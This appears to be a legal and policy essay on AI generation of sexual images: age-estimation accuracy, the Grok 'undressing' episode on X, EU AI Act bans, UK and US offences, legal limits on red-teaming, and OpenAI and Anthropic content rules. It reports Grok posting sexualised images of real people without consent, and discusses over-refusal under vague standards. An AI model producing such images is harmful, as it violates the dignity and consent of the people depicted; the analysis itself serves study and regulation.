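#### How accurately can anyone judge age?

People are poor at guessing ages from faces. In a 2015 study, Hu Han and colleagues asked online workers to estimate ages from police photographs, and their estimates were off by an average of 6.3 years. British shops allow for this by asking customers who look under 25 to prove they are 18.

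Software estimates age more accurately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six age-estimation programs in 2024. The best program's average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years for the best program in 2014 on the same set of visa photographs. Errors were nearly always larger for women's faces than for men's, which is a problem here because most sexual fakes show women.

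These are averages over many ages, but they allow a rough estimate of the mistakes near 18. If a program is as likely to guess too high as too low, and its errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 3.1 years, it would judge about 30% of 20-year-olds to be under 18 and about 30% of 16-year-olds to be 18 or over. For people guessing with an average error of 6.3 years, both figures would be about 40%.

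Age-estimation programs usually perform better on young faces than on old ones, so 30% is probably too high. But even with half the average error, they would still misclassify about 15% of 20-year-olds.

A company can let fewer minors pass as adults if it accepts wrongly rejecting more adults. If it treats everyone who looks under 25 as too young, then under the first set of assumptions only about 1% of 16-year-olds would pass as adults, but it would also reject about 90% of 20-year-olds. That many errors may be acceptable for refusing to generate a sexual picture, but not for sending people to prison.

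#### The figure of disputed age

In test case 6, a figure looks under 18 but its maker states that it is an adult. The error rates do not apply to it directly, because an error is the difference between an estimated age and a true age, and an invented figure has no true age. A program that returns "17" has estimated how old a real person with that face would probably be. That is useful evidence, but only of how old the figure looks.

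The measurements still show how much judgments of apparent age can vary near the legal threshold. If people typically misjudge the age of real faces by several years, two jurors may easily disagree about whether a figure looks 16 or 20 without either being mistaken about a fact. Age estimators also work from faces, whereas a viewer's impression of a sexual image also depends on the body, clothes and setting. NIST's results are of little use for assessing drawn characters, whose proportions no real person has.

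If the figure plainly looks like a young child, neither this uncertainty nor the maker's statement would help him in England or Canada. If the figure might be 17 or 22, the statement is some evidence of what he was trying to depict, and a prosecutor who has to prove apparent age beyond reasonable doubt may well fail. A company does not have to meet that standard of proof and can refuse doubtful cases.

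For sexual images of children, the EU ban relies on the 2011 directive and has no apparent-age test of its own. National courts therefore largely decide what counts as "appearing to be" a child, and they could reach different decisions about the same invented figure.

### The EU's claim of proportionality

Recital 14 acknowledges that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but describes the interference as proportionate because the prohibitions are "closely tailored". For intimate images of adults, it cites the limits on realism, identity and increased nudity, and the exception for consent.

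These limits do real work. They leave cartoons, invented adults, most swimwear and the brightening of an existing nude outside the ban.

The recital is less convincing when it describes the prohibitions as "aligned" with the directive on violence against women. The offence in that directive requires publication and likely harm, while the ban on AI systems requires neither. The ban also covers nudity alone, which the directive may not. There are good reasons for a rule about tools to be wider than a rule about crimes, but the recital does not give them here.

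It also does not mention political satire. None of the listed limits clearly excludes the photorealistic version of test case 7, which shows the prime minister in bed with an oil executive, so a magazine that generated the image would have to rely on the general right to free expression.

Recital 14 lists no comparable limits for sexual images of children. Only the intimate-image ban requires an identifiable person, so the case that the ban on sexual images of children is proportionate has to rest on the danger to children in general, and the evidence about such indirect harm is disputed.

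On 2 December 2026, the day the bans took effect, the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on how they work and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Companies had to start applying these definitions while the guidance on them could still change. Even the final version will not bind judges, so questions about the face swap and the six-fingered hand may remain open until somebody litigates them.

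## Laws against the tools that generate prohibited images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok has a public account on X, so when a user asked it to alter a stranger's photograph, it would post the result where anyone could see it. It usually refused to produce full nudity, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, but it would put people into bikinis and other revealing clothes. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI made Grok and owned X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

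The main argument for regulating the tool as well as the image is that all these images came from one company, which could change what Grok did for everyone at once. Under a law against making or sharing such images, each user would be committing a separate offence, and there would be a huge number of them. Police would have to identify each user, and prosecutors would have to prove what that user knew about consent.

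A tool is harder for a court to judge than an image it can look at, because the court has to consider images that the tool might produce, most of which nobody has made.

### Counting Grok's images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images. The estimate is often stated as fact, for example in the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An OpenAI model sorted them, and researchers checked the images of children by hand, according to Red Hot Cyber. CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65%, as sexualised. It applied that share to all the images Grok had made, about 4.6 million, to reach the total of 3,002,712 given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok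 flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

The total depends much more on how CCDH defined "sexualised" than on chance variation, which in a sample this large would change it by only about 1%. CCDH counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not assess whether people had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out, so Musk's picture of himself would presumably count. The estimate is based on what the images showed, and nobody knows how many of them wronged someone.

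CCDH's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample. From chance variation alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson reached a lower estimate. They used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge which were sexual, then checked a selection themselves. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. In the previous nine days, Grok had posted only 311,762 images in total.

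The two estimates are compatible because the Times counted only women and deliberately erred on the low side. A third count, by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, supports their general scale. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Nine days at that rate would produce about 1.4 million.

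AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2% of more than 20,000 images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This is four times CCDH's share for children, but it includes non-sexual images and people who looked exactly 18.

### What X changed, and what the authorities did

X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January. The following week, X said nobody could use Grok's account on X to make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* found that the share of such images on X had dropped below 10% by 13–14 January.

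Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced depictions of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that users could generate depictions of full nudity and sexual acts. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem persisted.

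One company's decision sharply reduced the images on X within about two weeks, which no number of prosecutions could have done. But the company left its app largely unchanged, so legislators have good reason not to rely on voluntary changes.

Malaysia and some other countries blocked Grok, and some of them lifted their bans after xAI added safeguards. In January the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The same month, Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI over explicit fakes of her. In March a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop Grok from generating undressed images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 a day.

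Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also opened an investigation and was still giving updates on it in an October announcement (Ofcom, 2026). In the same announcement, Ofcom also criticised how X handled illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### The EU bans

The European Parliament announced in June 2026 that its members had approved a ban on "nudifier" apps (*AI Act*, 2026). The final text added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists practices the EU considers too harmful to allow. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

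Point (ba) is a harm-based rule that covers systems that generate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) is depiction-based because it covers systems that generate CSAM as defined in Directive 2011/93, including realistic images of invented children. A generator that produces photorealistic nudes of invented adults breaks neither rule, but it can break point (bb) if it produces such images of invented children.

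Some member states may use the directive's exception for realistic images that a person makes and keeps privately. In those states, a person could lawfully make such an image, but a company that supplied a tool designed to make it would probably break the AI Act.

#### When a provider is liable

A provider is a company or person that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. A provider can break either rule in two ways.

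The simpler violation is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material, such as an app advertised as a way to undress strangers in images. General safeguards do not make such a system legal, but a service that makes intimate images of consenting adults can operate if it can reliably collect and prove their consent.

General-purpose generators such as Grok are not designed for this purpose. Their providers are liable only if three things are true:

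1. The system's design, training or features make the prohibited output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
2. Users can get that output without significant technical modification.
3. The provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A company may therefore build a model that can produce such images, as long as it controls what users can get from it. Recital 12 lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and letting people report it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

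Grok in early January is a useful test of the ban, although the ban did not yet exist. Once users had produced thousands of undressed pictures, more were foreseeable, and getting one took only a typed request. X's later restrictions suggest that better safeguards were available. But the ban usually doesn't cover ordinary swimwear, so many of CCDH's three million images would not have counted. The nudity that AI Forensics found on the app and website would have made a much stronger case.

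#### Is the standard too vague?

A possible criticism of the safeguards standard is that a provider cannot tell in advance whether it has done enough. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts ones that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, and neither sets a numerical threshold. If a generator receives a million prohibited requests a year and blocks 99.9% of them, it still produces 1,000 illegal images. The provider could call that reliable, but a regulator with 1,000 complaints could reasonably disagree.

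"Reproducible" is also unclear. A request that works every time produces a reproducible result, but one that works once in 500 attempts might not, even though a determined user could make 500 attempts in an afternoon. Because the state of the art improves, a safeguard that was adequate in December could be inadequate by the summer even if the provider changed nothing.

Product-safety law often relies on standards like these. If the law set a fixed failure rate instead, companies could aim for that rate and stop there, and the figure would soon be out of date. The stronger objection to these standards is that a company risks a large fine if it generates a prohibited picture and normally pays nothing for refusing a lawful one, so the less certain it is about the standard, the more lawful requests it will probably refuse. The Commission's guidelines, still in draft, could help by giving examples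 of adequate safeguards.

#### Users

The rule is narrower for users, whom the AI Act calls deployers. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of generating the prohibited material. A designer who uses a poorly protected generator for advertising does not break the ban, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude. An employee of an online service who deliberately makes fake nudes for customers puts the service in breach, whether the software was built for that or the employee found a way to misuse it.

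The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. So the man in test case 2, who uses AI at home to make a fake nude of his colleague, probably does not break the ban, though he may break his country's criminal law.

#### Models released for download

The AI Act exempts most free and open-source AI systems from its rules, but not from the Article 5 prohibitions. The developer of a downloadable generator must therefore have adequate safeguards. Before release, the developer can clean the training data and train the model to refuse prohibited requests, but afterwards it cannot monitor users or withdraw the copies they have downloaded. Recital 12 allows for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, "including its release and distribution strategy".

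How much protection this gives a developer depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Developers of downloadable models face little risk of liability if removing a safeguard counts as significant even when an amateur can do it in ten minutes. Otherwise, they may be liable for what strangers do to their software. A developer that publishes only a model, without an app around it, might also argue that it has not supplied an AI "system", because the Act treats models and systems separately.

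The legal position is clearer for somebody who adapts a downloaded model to make nudes of real people and then publishes it as an AI system. He becomes a provider himself, and his system's purpose is to generate the prohibited material.

#### Fines and enforcement

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification service with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000. Its owner might treat that as a cost of doing business, and would probably care more about an order to withdraw the product.

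The European Commission can directly supervise an AI system that is part of a very large online platform, such as Grok on X. On the day the bans took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court.

Some critics think the EU still acts too late and in the wrong places. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Those 46 are about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Many of the other matches were search results for pages whose content had gone or might never have existed.

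They also found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification app. The bans cover supplying or using an AI system, and a page that only links to one may do neither. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these pages and the misuse of downloadable models, and want payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. The case for these checks is strong when the operator is offshore, where a fine may be impossible to collect. But the more companies have to police their customers, the greater the risk that lawful adult businesses lose their bank accounts.

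### The British offences

Section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, inserted by *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026), makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "generator of purported intimate images". The offence covers programs, electronic files and online services. It has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison, six times the maximum for using such a tool to make one picture.

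The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the supplier provided the tool for making fake nudes. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the supplier wanted anyone to make them. A jury could consider how the supplier advertised the tool, what its buttons do and how customers use it. Someone who sells an app called "Undress" cannot avoid liability just by describing it as a fashion tool in the small print.

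The supplier has a defence if he proves that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. This looks stricter than the EU's standard. A company with good safeguards overall might satisfy the AI Act but lose the English defence because it overlooked one simple precaution. Consent matters only to the defence, so a service for adults who want fake nudes of themselves may fall within the offence and have to rely on that defence.

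It is uncertain how far section 66I covers general-purpose generators. A reasonable person would not normally say that a company supplies a general image generator *for use* in making fake nudes just because a few customers misuse it, but might say so of a company that knows misuse is widespread and keeps the feature running. Prosecutors have had little time to test this.

Internet companies that only transmit data are exempt. A host is exempt if it did not know that a customer had uploaded a nudification tool and removes it promptly after finding out. Directors and managers are also guilty if they consented to or connived in the company's offence. British companies can be guilty for what they do abroad, but prosecutors will find it much harder to reach foreign operators.

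#### Generators of child abuse images

Parliament created a separate offence for tools that make sexual images of children. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) contains section 46A, which prohibits making, adapting, possessing or supplying such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, which often contains the likeness of real children.

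Section 46A was not yet in force on 25 August 2026, when *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) still marked it as "prospective". Making the images themselves is already a crime.

A tool can be covered even if it produces only images of invented children. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the definition includes both photorealistic images and prohibited drawings, so a model adapted to produce illegal cartoons of such children would count. The parallel Scottish offence does not cover drawings.

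Once section 46A is in force, a person who downloads a CSAM generator can go to prison even if they never use it, whereas section 66I does not cover mere possession of a nudification tool. The section 46A offence does not require harm to an identifiable victim, but it is easier to justify than a ban on possessing drawings because the tool can produce unlimited realistic images and an adapted model has few innocent uses.

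Someone who possesses or supplies such a tool can avoid conviction by proving that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. Safeguards are not a defence, presumably because a person who adapts a model to make CSAM would not try to prevent it from doing so.

| Rule | Must the image show a real person? | Does it cover general-purpose generators? | Do safeguards help the supplier? | Maximum penalty |
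|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, point (ba) | Yes | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate | Yes | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU, point (bb) | No | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate | Yes | Same |
| Section 66I | Yes | Depends on what a reasonable person would think | Yes, if the supplier proves he took all reasonable steps | 3 years in prison |
| Section 46A (not in force in August 2026) | No | Probably only if someone has adapted them | No | 5 years in prison |

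The Act's measures on online harm also include a power for the government to regulate illegal AI-generated content, according to *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Ministers could use this power to regulate chatbots without waiting for another Act.

### Action in the United States

The United States appears to have no federal law aimed specifically at nudification tools. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publishing fake sexual images, so a company that only delivers a picture to the user who requested it is hard to prosecute under it. Grok was unusual because its own account posted the results, but the Act does not cover bikini pictures, so most of those posts probably fell outside it.

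State and local officials have used other laws. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's unfair-competition law, arguing that a business built on violating other laws competes unfairly. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January 2026.

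Since that month, California law has also let victims and public prosecutors sue people who knowingly help run a deepfake pornography service. If a supplier, such as a hosting or payment company, keeps serving the site after receiving evidence of what the site does, the law presumes the supplier knows. This is close to what Shultz and colleagues want in Europe.

Minnesota senators considered a broader bill in 2025 that would have required companies to block access to nudification functions in the state or face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Such a rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to investigate consent, but it also stops a woman from using the software on a picture of herself.

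Any such law must comply with the First Amendment. In a 2001 case about a program for unlocking DVDs, a federal appeals court in New York held that computer code is speech, but upheld a ban on distributing the program because the ban was aimed at what the program did. A state could defend a ban on nudification programs in the same way. A defendant would answer that a nudification program's function is to make pictures, and that whether the ban applies depends on what those pictures show. Under *Reed*, that dependence on content could subject the ban to strict scrutiny.

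Section 230 may be less of an obstacle. It shields online platforms from liability only for information that somebody else provides, and a company whose own model produced the picture arguably helped to create it. Courts have not settled the question.

### Testing without breaking the law

To find out whether its safeguards work, a developer has to try to defeat them, a practice known as red-teaming. If a test gets the model to produce CSAM, the tester may have committed a serious crime. The developer can safely count how often its model refuses requests, but finding out what happens when it doesn't refuse requires letting it produce the image.

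Consent solves most of the testing problem for fake nudes of adults. A company can recruit adults who agree to let it generate intimate images of them, and those images are then lawful to make under European and English law. However, testing with volunteers cannot show whether a filter recognises a particular politician. Testing is hardest under depiction-based rules such as those on CSAM, where consent cannot make an image lawful because the law prohibits it whether or not it shows a real person.

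#### The United Kingdom

In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, about the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) admitted that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for illegal sexual images. The government's first solution was a power to authorise tests for CSAM. According to a memorandum to the UK Parliament, ministers replaced it with a power to create defences to a wider set of offences. Hanson wrote that the defences would cover tests for non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography, as well as CSAM tests that involve no image, such as testing whether a chatbot gives advice on grooming.

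Before the power protects anyone, ministers must make regulations and Parliament must approve them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), and the tester must then be authorised. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) names AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely candidates. Authorisation reduces the risk that a collector of abuse images will claim to be a researcher. It may also exclude independent academics and small companies, who would have to apply before they could look for faults.

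The defences in sections 66I and 46A cover criminal investigations, the security services and Ofcom, but do not mention developers. A company that tests whether its model can make a fake nude of a non-consenting adult might claim a reasonable excuse under section 66E, but a court would have to agree.

#### The European Union

The EU ban on CSAM generators does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, which covers people who had lawful authority for conduct that would otherwise be criminal. Examples in Recital 13 include police investigations and the "legitimate use" of a system in red-teaming to check whether it complies with the ban.

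This is more permissive than the British approach because it mentions no licence, but it offers less legal certainty. The defence has to exist in national law, and a recital to an EU regulation does not amend a country's criminal code. For a laboratory with offices in two member states, the same test could be lawful in one and a crime in the other. A cautious company would ask prosecutors in each country before starting, and might not get a clear answer.

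#### The United States

Federal law appears to have no general exemption for AI testing. A person charged with possessing CSAM has a defence if he had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. Section 1466A has the same defence for possessing obscene images of invented children. Neither defence covers producing the images, and a serious test could easily generate more than two.

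The First Amendment protects non-obscene images of invented children, but a tester cannot know beforehand whether the model will produce an obscene image or one that shows a recognisable child. The right recognised in *Anderegg* does not help either, because it belongs to a person at home, not to a company in its office.

Good intentions may not protect someone from liability. Dean Boland, the lawyer who made morphed images as courtroom exhibits, had to pay damages. Prosecutors would probably not charge a well-known developer that reports its results and destroys the images. An independent researcher can be less confident of avoiding charges, and neither has a legal guarantee against prosecution.

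## Where published AI content policies draw the line

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish two sets of rules that affect sexual content. One describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the other lists what customers may not use them for. A request can therefore break the customer rules even if the model refuses it, and a model may refuse a request that those rules don't forbid.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The version OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025 has detailed rules on sexual content, and OpenAI reorganised the document a year later. Customers must also follow OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November. Anthropic describes how it wants its model, Claude, to behave in a constitution dated 21 January 2026. Its rules for customers, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on 12 November. Most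 of the changes in that version clarified existing rules, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

These documents are better evidence of what the companies intend than of what their models do. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* has a similar warning about Claude.

### Sexual content involving minors

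Both companies ban sexual content involving minors, and both apply the ban to fiction.

The 2025 Model Spec divided unwanted content into three groups. The model could produce sensitive content, such as erotica, in suitable contexts. It could produce restricted content, such as hazardous instructions, only by reworking text the user supplied, for example by translating it. It could never produce prohibited content, which consisted only of sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real". No developer or user could override this rule.

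In one OpenAI example, a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with his maths teacher. The model should refuse, but may offer a story about the psychological and legal consequences without sexual detail. The English and American laws on images of children would not apply to the original request, because it asks for text. OpenAI can still ban it, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies.

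OpenAI allowed the model to translate or summarise other unwanted material because a user who already has a text can do little extra harm with a reworded version. The same is true of a story about a child, but OpenAI did not extend the exception to such stories. The ban therefore depends on what a text depicts, even when a particular output adds no harm. It also prevented the model from translating an abuser's explicit messages for a child-protection worker. The Spec allowed non-graphic discussion of the subject for education and non-graphic accounts of abuse that someone had suffered, but explicit messages fit neither exception.

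Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to create CSAM, including AI-generated CSAM, or to "fetishize or sexualize minors, including in fictional settings". It defines a minor as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction", even where the age of consent is lower.

Anthropic lists no exceptions, but the verb "sexualize" in its rule can exclude some of the same content as OpenAI's exceptions. A survivor's account of childhood abuse is sexual content involving a minor, so OpenAI needed an exception for it. The account does not sexualize the child, so it arguably falls outside Anthropic's rule. But the verb needs interpretation, and careful readers could disagree about whether a passage in Nabokov's *Lolita* sexualizes the girl or exposes the narrator who does.

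OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit "sexualizing children" and CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated". The CSAM ban therefore covers synthetic images, but the wording leaves unclear whether it covers images of invented children, because a synthetic image can also show a real child. A customer could argue that "anyone under 18" means a real person, much as Seaton's lawyers argued about the word "person" in US law. The 2025 Spec ruled out that reading, but it was addressed to the model rather than to customers.

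Both companies report CSAM to the authorities. Anthropic commits to reporting CSAM, activity that helps people produce or spread it, and cases where a child may be in imminent danger. This commitment does not mention fiction that sexualises a minor. A user who writes such fiction with Claude breaks the policy and may lose their account, but Anthropic has not promised to report them. The ban applies whether or not a real child is at risk, but the commitment to report partly depends on that risk.

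### Real adults

For images of real adults, both companies' customer rules depend on consent. OpenAI prohibits "non-consensual intimate content". Anthropic prohibits creating, distributing, promoting or threatening to share non-consensual intimate images, and prohibits "tools designed to produce" them. In test case 2, the man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it private would break both companies' rules, though he generally commits no US federal crime.

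Claude does not produce photorealistic images or video, according to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, so it could not make that picture anyway. Anthropic's rule matters more for text and code, where it would cover a customer who asks Claude to build a nudification website or write a message threatening to post a fake.

A second OpenAI rule prohibits using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This rule is about deception, so a prominently labelled fake might not break it. If the fake were sexual, it would still break the rule on intimate content, which applies whether or not anyone is deceived.

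These consent rules govern what customers may do, but a model cannot check whether the woman in a photograph agreed. The 2025 Model Spec largely avoided the problem by prohibiting erotica of any kind outside certain contexts. It also barred "depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities". That rule concerns what happens in the scene, so an invented rape scene counts as non-consensual even though it shows nobody real, while a deepfake of a colleague apparently enjoying sex does not, even though she never agreed to the picture.

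In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI promised a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes. But the promise was in a comment about its future plans, and the Spec separates such comments from its instructions to the model. The clearest instruction against making the colleague's picture was the general rule on erotica, which had an exception for artistic contexts. A user who called the picture art would still have broken the customer rules, but the model had less explicit guidance for refusing him.

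The Spec also told the model to assume that users had the right to provide whatever content they uploaded. This is reasonable when someone wants an essay proofread. But when someone uploads a photograph of a colleague, permission to use the photograph is much less important than permission to make a sexual image from it. The Spec limited the potential harm by forbidding the model to add new unwanted content, which would include a naked body, to uploaded material.

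Neither company's customer rules define "intimate", so it is unclear whether the term would cover the bikini pictures that Grok produced in January. Both companies' rules against harassment might cover them, as might Anthropic's rule against shaming or humiliating people. These rules depend on how the customer treats the woman, so they can apply however much clothing the picture shows.

These policies give political satire little protection. Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its rule against impersonation, but has no such exemption in its rules on intimate images or sexual content. OpenAI's rule on likeness would allow an obvious joke, since nobody would mistake it for a real photograph. But if a picture of a prime minister in bed with an oil executive counts as intimate, both companies' rules prohibit it without the prime minister's consent. A satirist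 refused under these rules has less reason to complain than one convicted by a court, because he can still draw the picture himself.

### Fictional adults

The two companies differ most over sexual content about fictional adults. Anthropic prohibits customers from using its products to depict sex acts, generate content "related to sexual fetishes or fantasies", or engage in erotic chats. The rule is based on what the content depicts, lists no exceptions, and covers a love scene in a novel as well as a picture.

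OpenAI's usage policies prohibit non-consensual intimate content and exposing minors to sexual material, but they have no general ban on sexual content about adults. A customer who asks for an explicit story about two fictional adults breaks neither rule, although the model may still decline to write it.

Under the 2025 Spec, the model would normally have declined, and OpenAI suggested that it offer a "steamy" but non-explicit version instead. The Spec made exceptions for scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts. It also treated refusing to explain sexual intercourse in medical terms as a violation.

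OpenAI gave its rule on erotica less authority than its rule on minors. Developers and users could not override either, but OpenAI could change the erotica rule for a particular product or users of a certain age. It wrote that it was exploring how to allow erotica "in age-appropriate contexts". OpenAI was evidently concerned about who might read the material, since no real person appears in it. This makes the rule on erotica closer to the Texas age-verification law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025 than to a ban on CSAM.

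An older version of Anthropic's policy defined prohibited sexual content partly by its purpose. It prohibited pornography and "content meant for sexual gratification", and gave descriptions of sex acts as an example. English law on drawings of children uses a similar test, based on whether an image was made for arousal. A sex-education leaflet is clearly not made for that purpose. Under the current wording, however, a leaflet that illustrates intercourse does "depict" it, and a psychologist's article about fetishism is "related to" fetishes.

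Anthropic presumably does not mean to ban either, and the section's heading refers to "sexually explicit content", which supports a narrower reading. The newer wording is easier to apply, because anyone can see whether a passage describes a sex act but may not be able to tell whether it was meant for a literary novel or for arousal. However, it is easier only because it ignores purpose, which is what separates the leaflet from pornography.

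The table compares the three documents with the most detailed rules on sexual content.

| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec (27 October 2025) | OpenAI's usage policies (20 November 2026) | Anthropic's Usage Policy (12 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sexual content involving minors banned in every context? | Yes, apart from non-graphic education and accounts of abuse | Yes, with no exceptions listed | Yes, with no exceptions listed |
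| Does that ban cover fiction and text? | Yes, expressly | Probably, but the wording is less clear | Yes, expressly |
| What protects real adults? | Mainly the general rule against erotica | A consent test | A consent test and a ban on explicit content |
| Is sexual content about fictional adults allowed? | Not by default | No general ban | No, if it is explicit |
| Which contexts are exempt from the rules on adult content? | Scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar | None listed | None listed |

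OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", but the company may approve exceptions to the policies for particular partners. Anthropic likewise forbids customers to bypass its safeguards without authorisation. An outsider who wants to test whether a model follows a company's content rules therefore needs that company's permission as well as a defence under criminal law.

### Wording that two readers could apply differently

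A written rule is useful for training or checking a model only if different graders, whether people or models, reach much the same answer when they apply it. Several of these rules would be hard to apply consistently.

The most obvious problem is age, because neither company's customer rules explain how to decide the age of an invented figure. In test case 6, which involves a figure of disputed age, one grader might accept the age the maker gives while another might go by appearance.

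OpenAI's ban on "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" could refer to the age of the users or of the characters. It appears in a list about teenagers' use of OpenAI's products, which suggests that it concerns roleplay by users under 18. An adult who plays a fantasy game in which a 15-year-old hero fights a dragon would break the rule only if "underaged" describes the characters. The ambiguity matters less for sexual roleplay, because the ban on sexualising children would cover an underage character anyway.

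The same policies forbid using OpenAI's services for "sexual violence". A customer who asks for help planning an assault clearly breaks this rule. A novelist who writes about a rape may not be breaking it, because she is depicting sexual violence, not committing or encouraging it. A grader who reads the rule as banning the topic, however, would mark her request as a violation.

Worked examples could settle such questions if they covered difficult cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point the same way. The 2025 example about the freshman and his teacher has the same weakness. The boy's school year indicates his age, the other character is an adult in authority, and the user asks directly for sexual content. The example gives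 readers little guidance on how the policy treats a coming-of-age novel in which two 17-year-olds spend the night together and the chapter ends at the bedroom door.

The 2025 Spec required the model to do nothing when two rules at the highest level of authority conflicted. For an image request, that usually means refusing, which is safe if the image itself is the danger. Refusing is a worse default when someone needs information, such as a parent who has found sexual messages on a child's phone and wants to know what they mean.

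### Categorical rules and judgment

A developer can give a model a rule that applies in all circumstances or train it to weigh the circumstances of each case. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for each approach. Clear rules make a model's behaviour more predictable, its violations easier to identify, and the model harder to manipulate. But nobody can anticipate every situation when writing a rule, and a model that follows one rigidly may defeat its purpose.

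Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules. Askell and colleagues think clear rules make the most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model.

Sexual images of children meet all three conditions. A mistake could produce an image of a real victim or give an offender something to use for grooming. Judgment is unreliable because the model often cannot identify the requester or determine whether a face belongs to a real child. And if a good enough explanation were sufficient to get such images, people who wanted them would keep inventing explanations. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* reports that users have tried to generate CSAM and other content that appears intended to fulfil sexual fantasies about minors.

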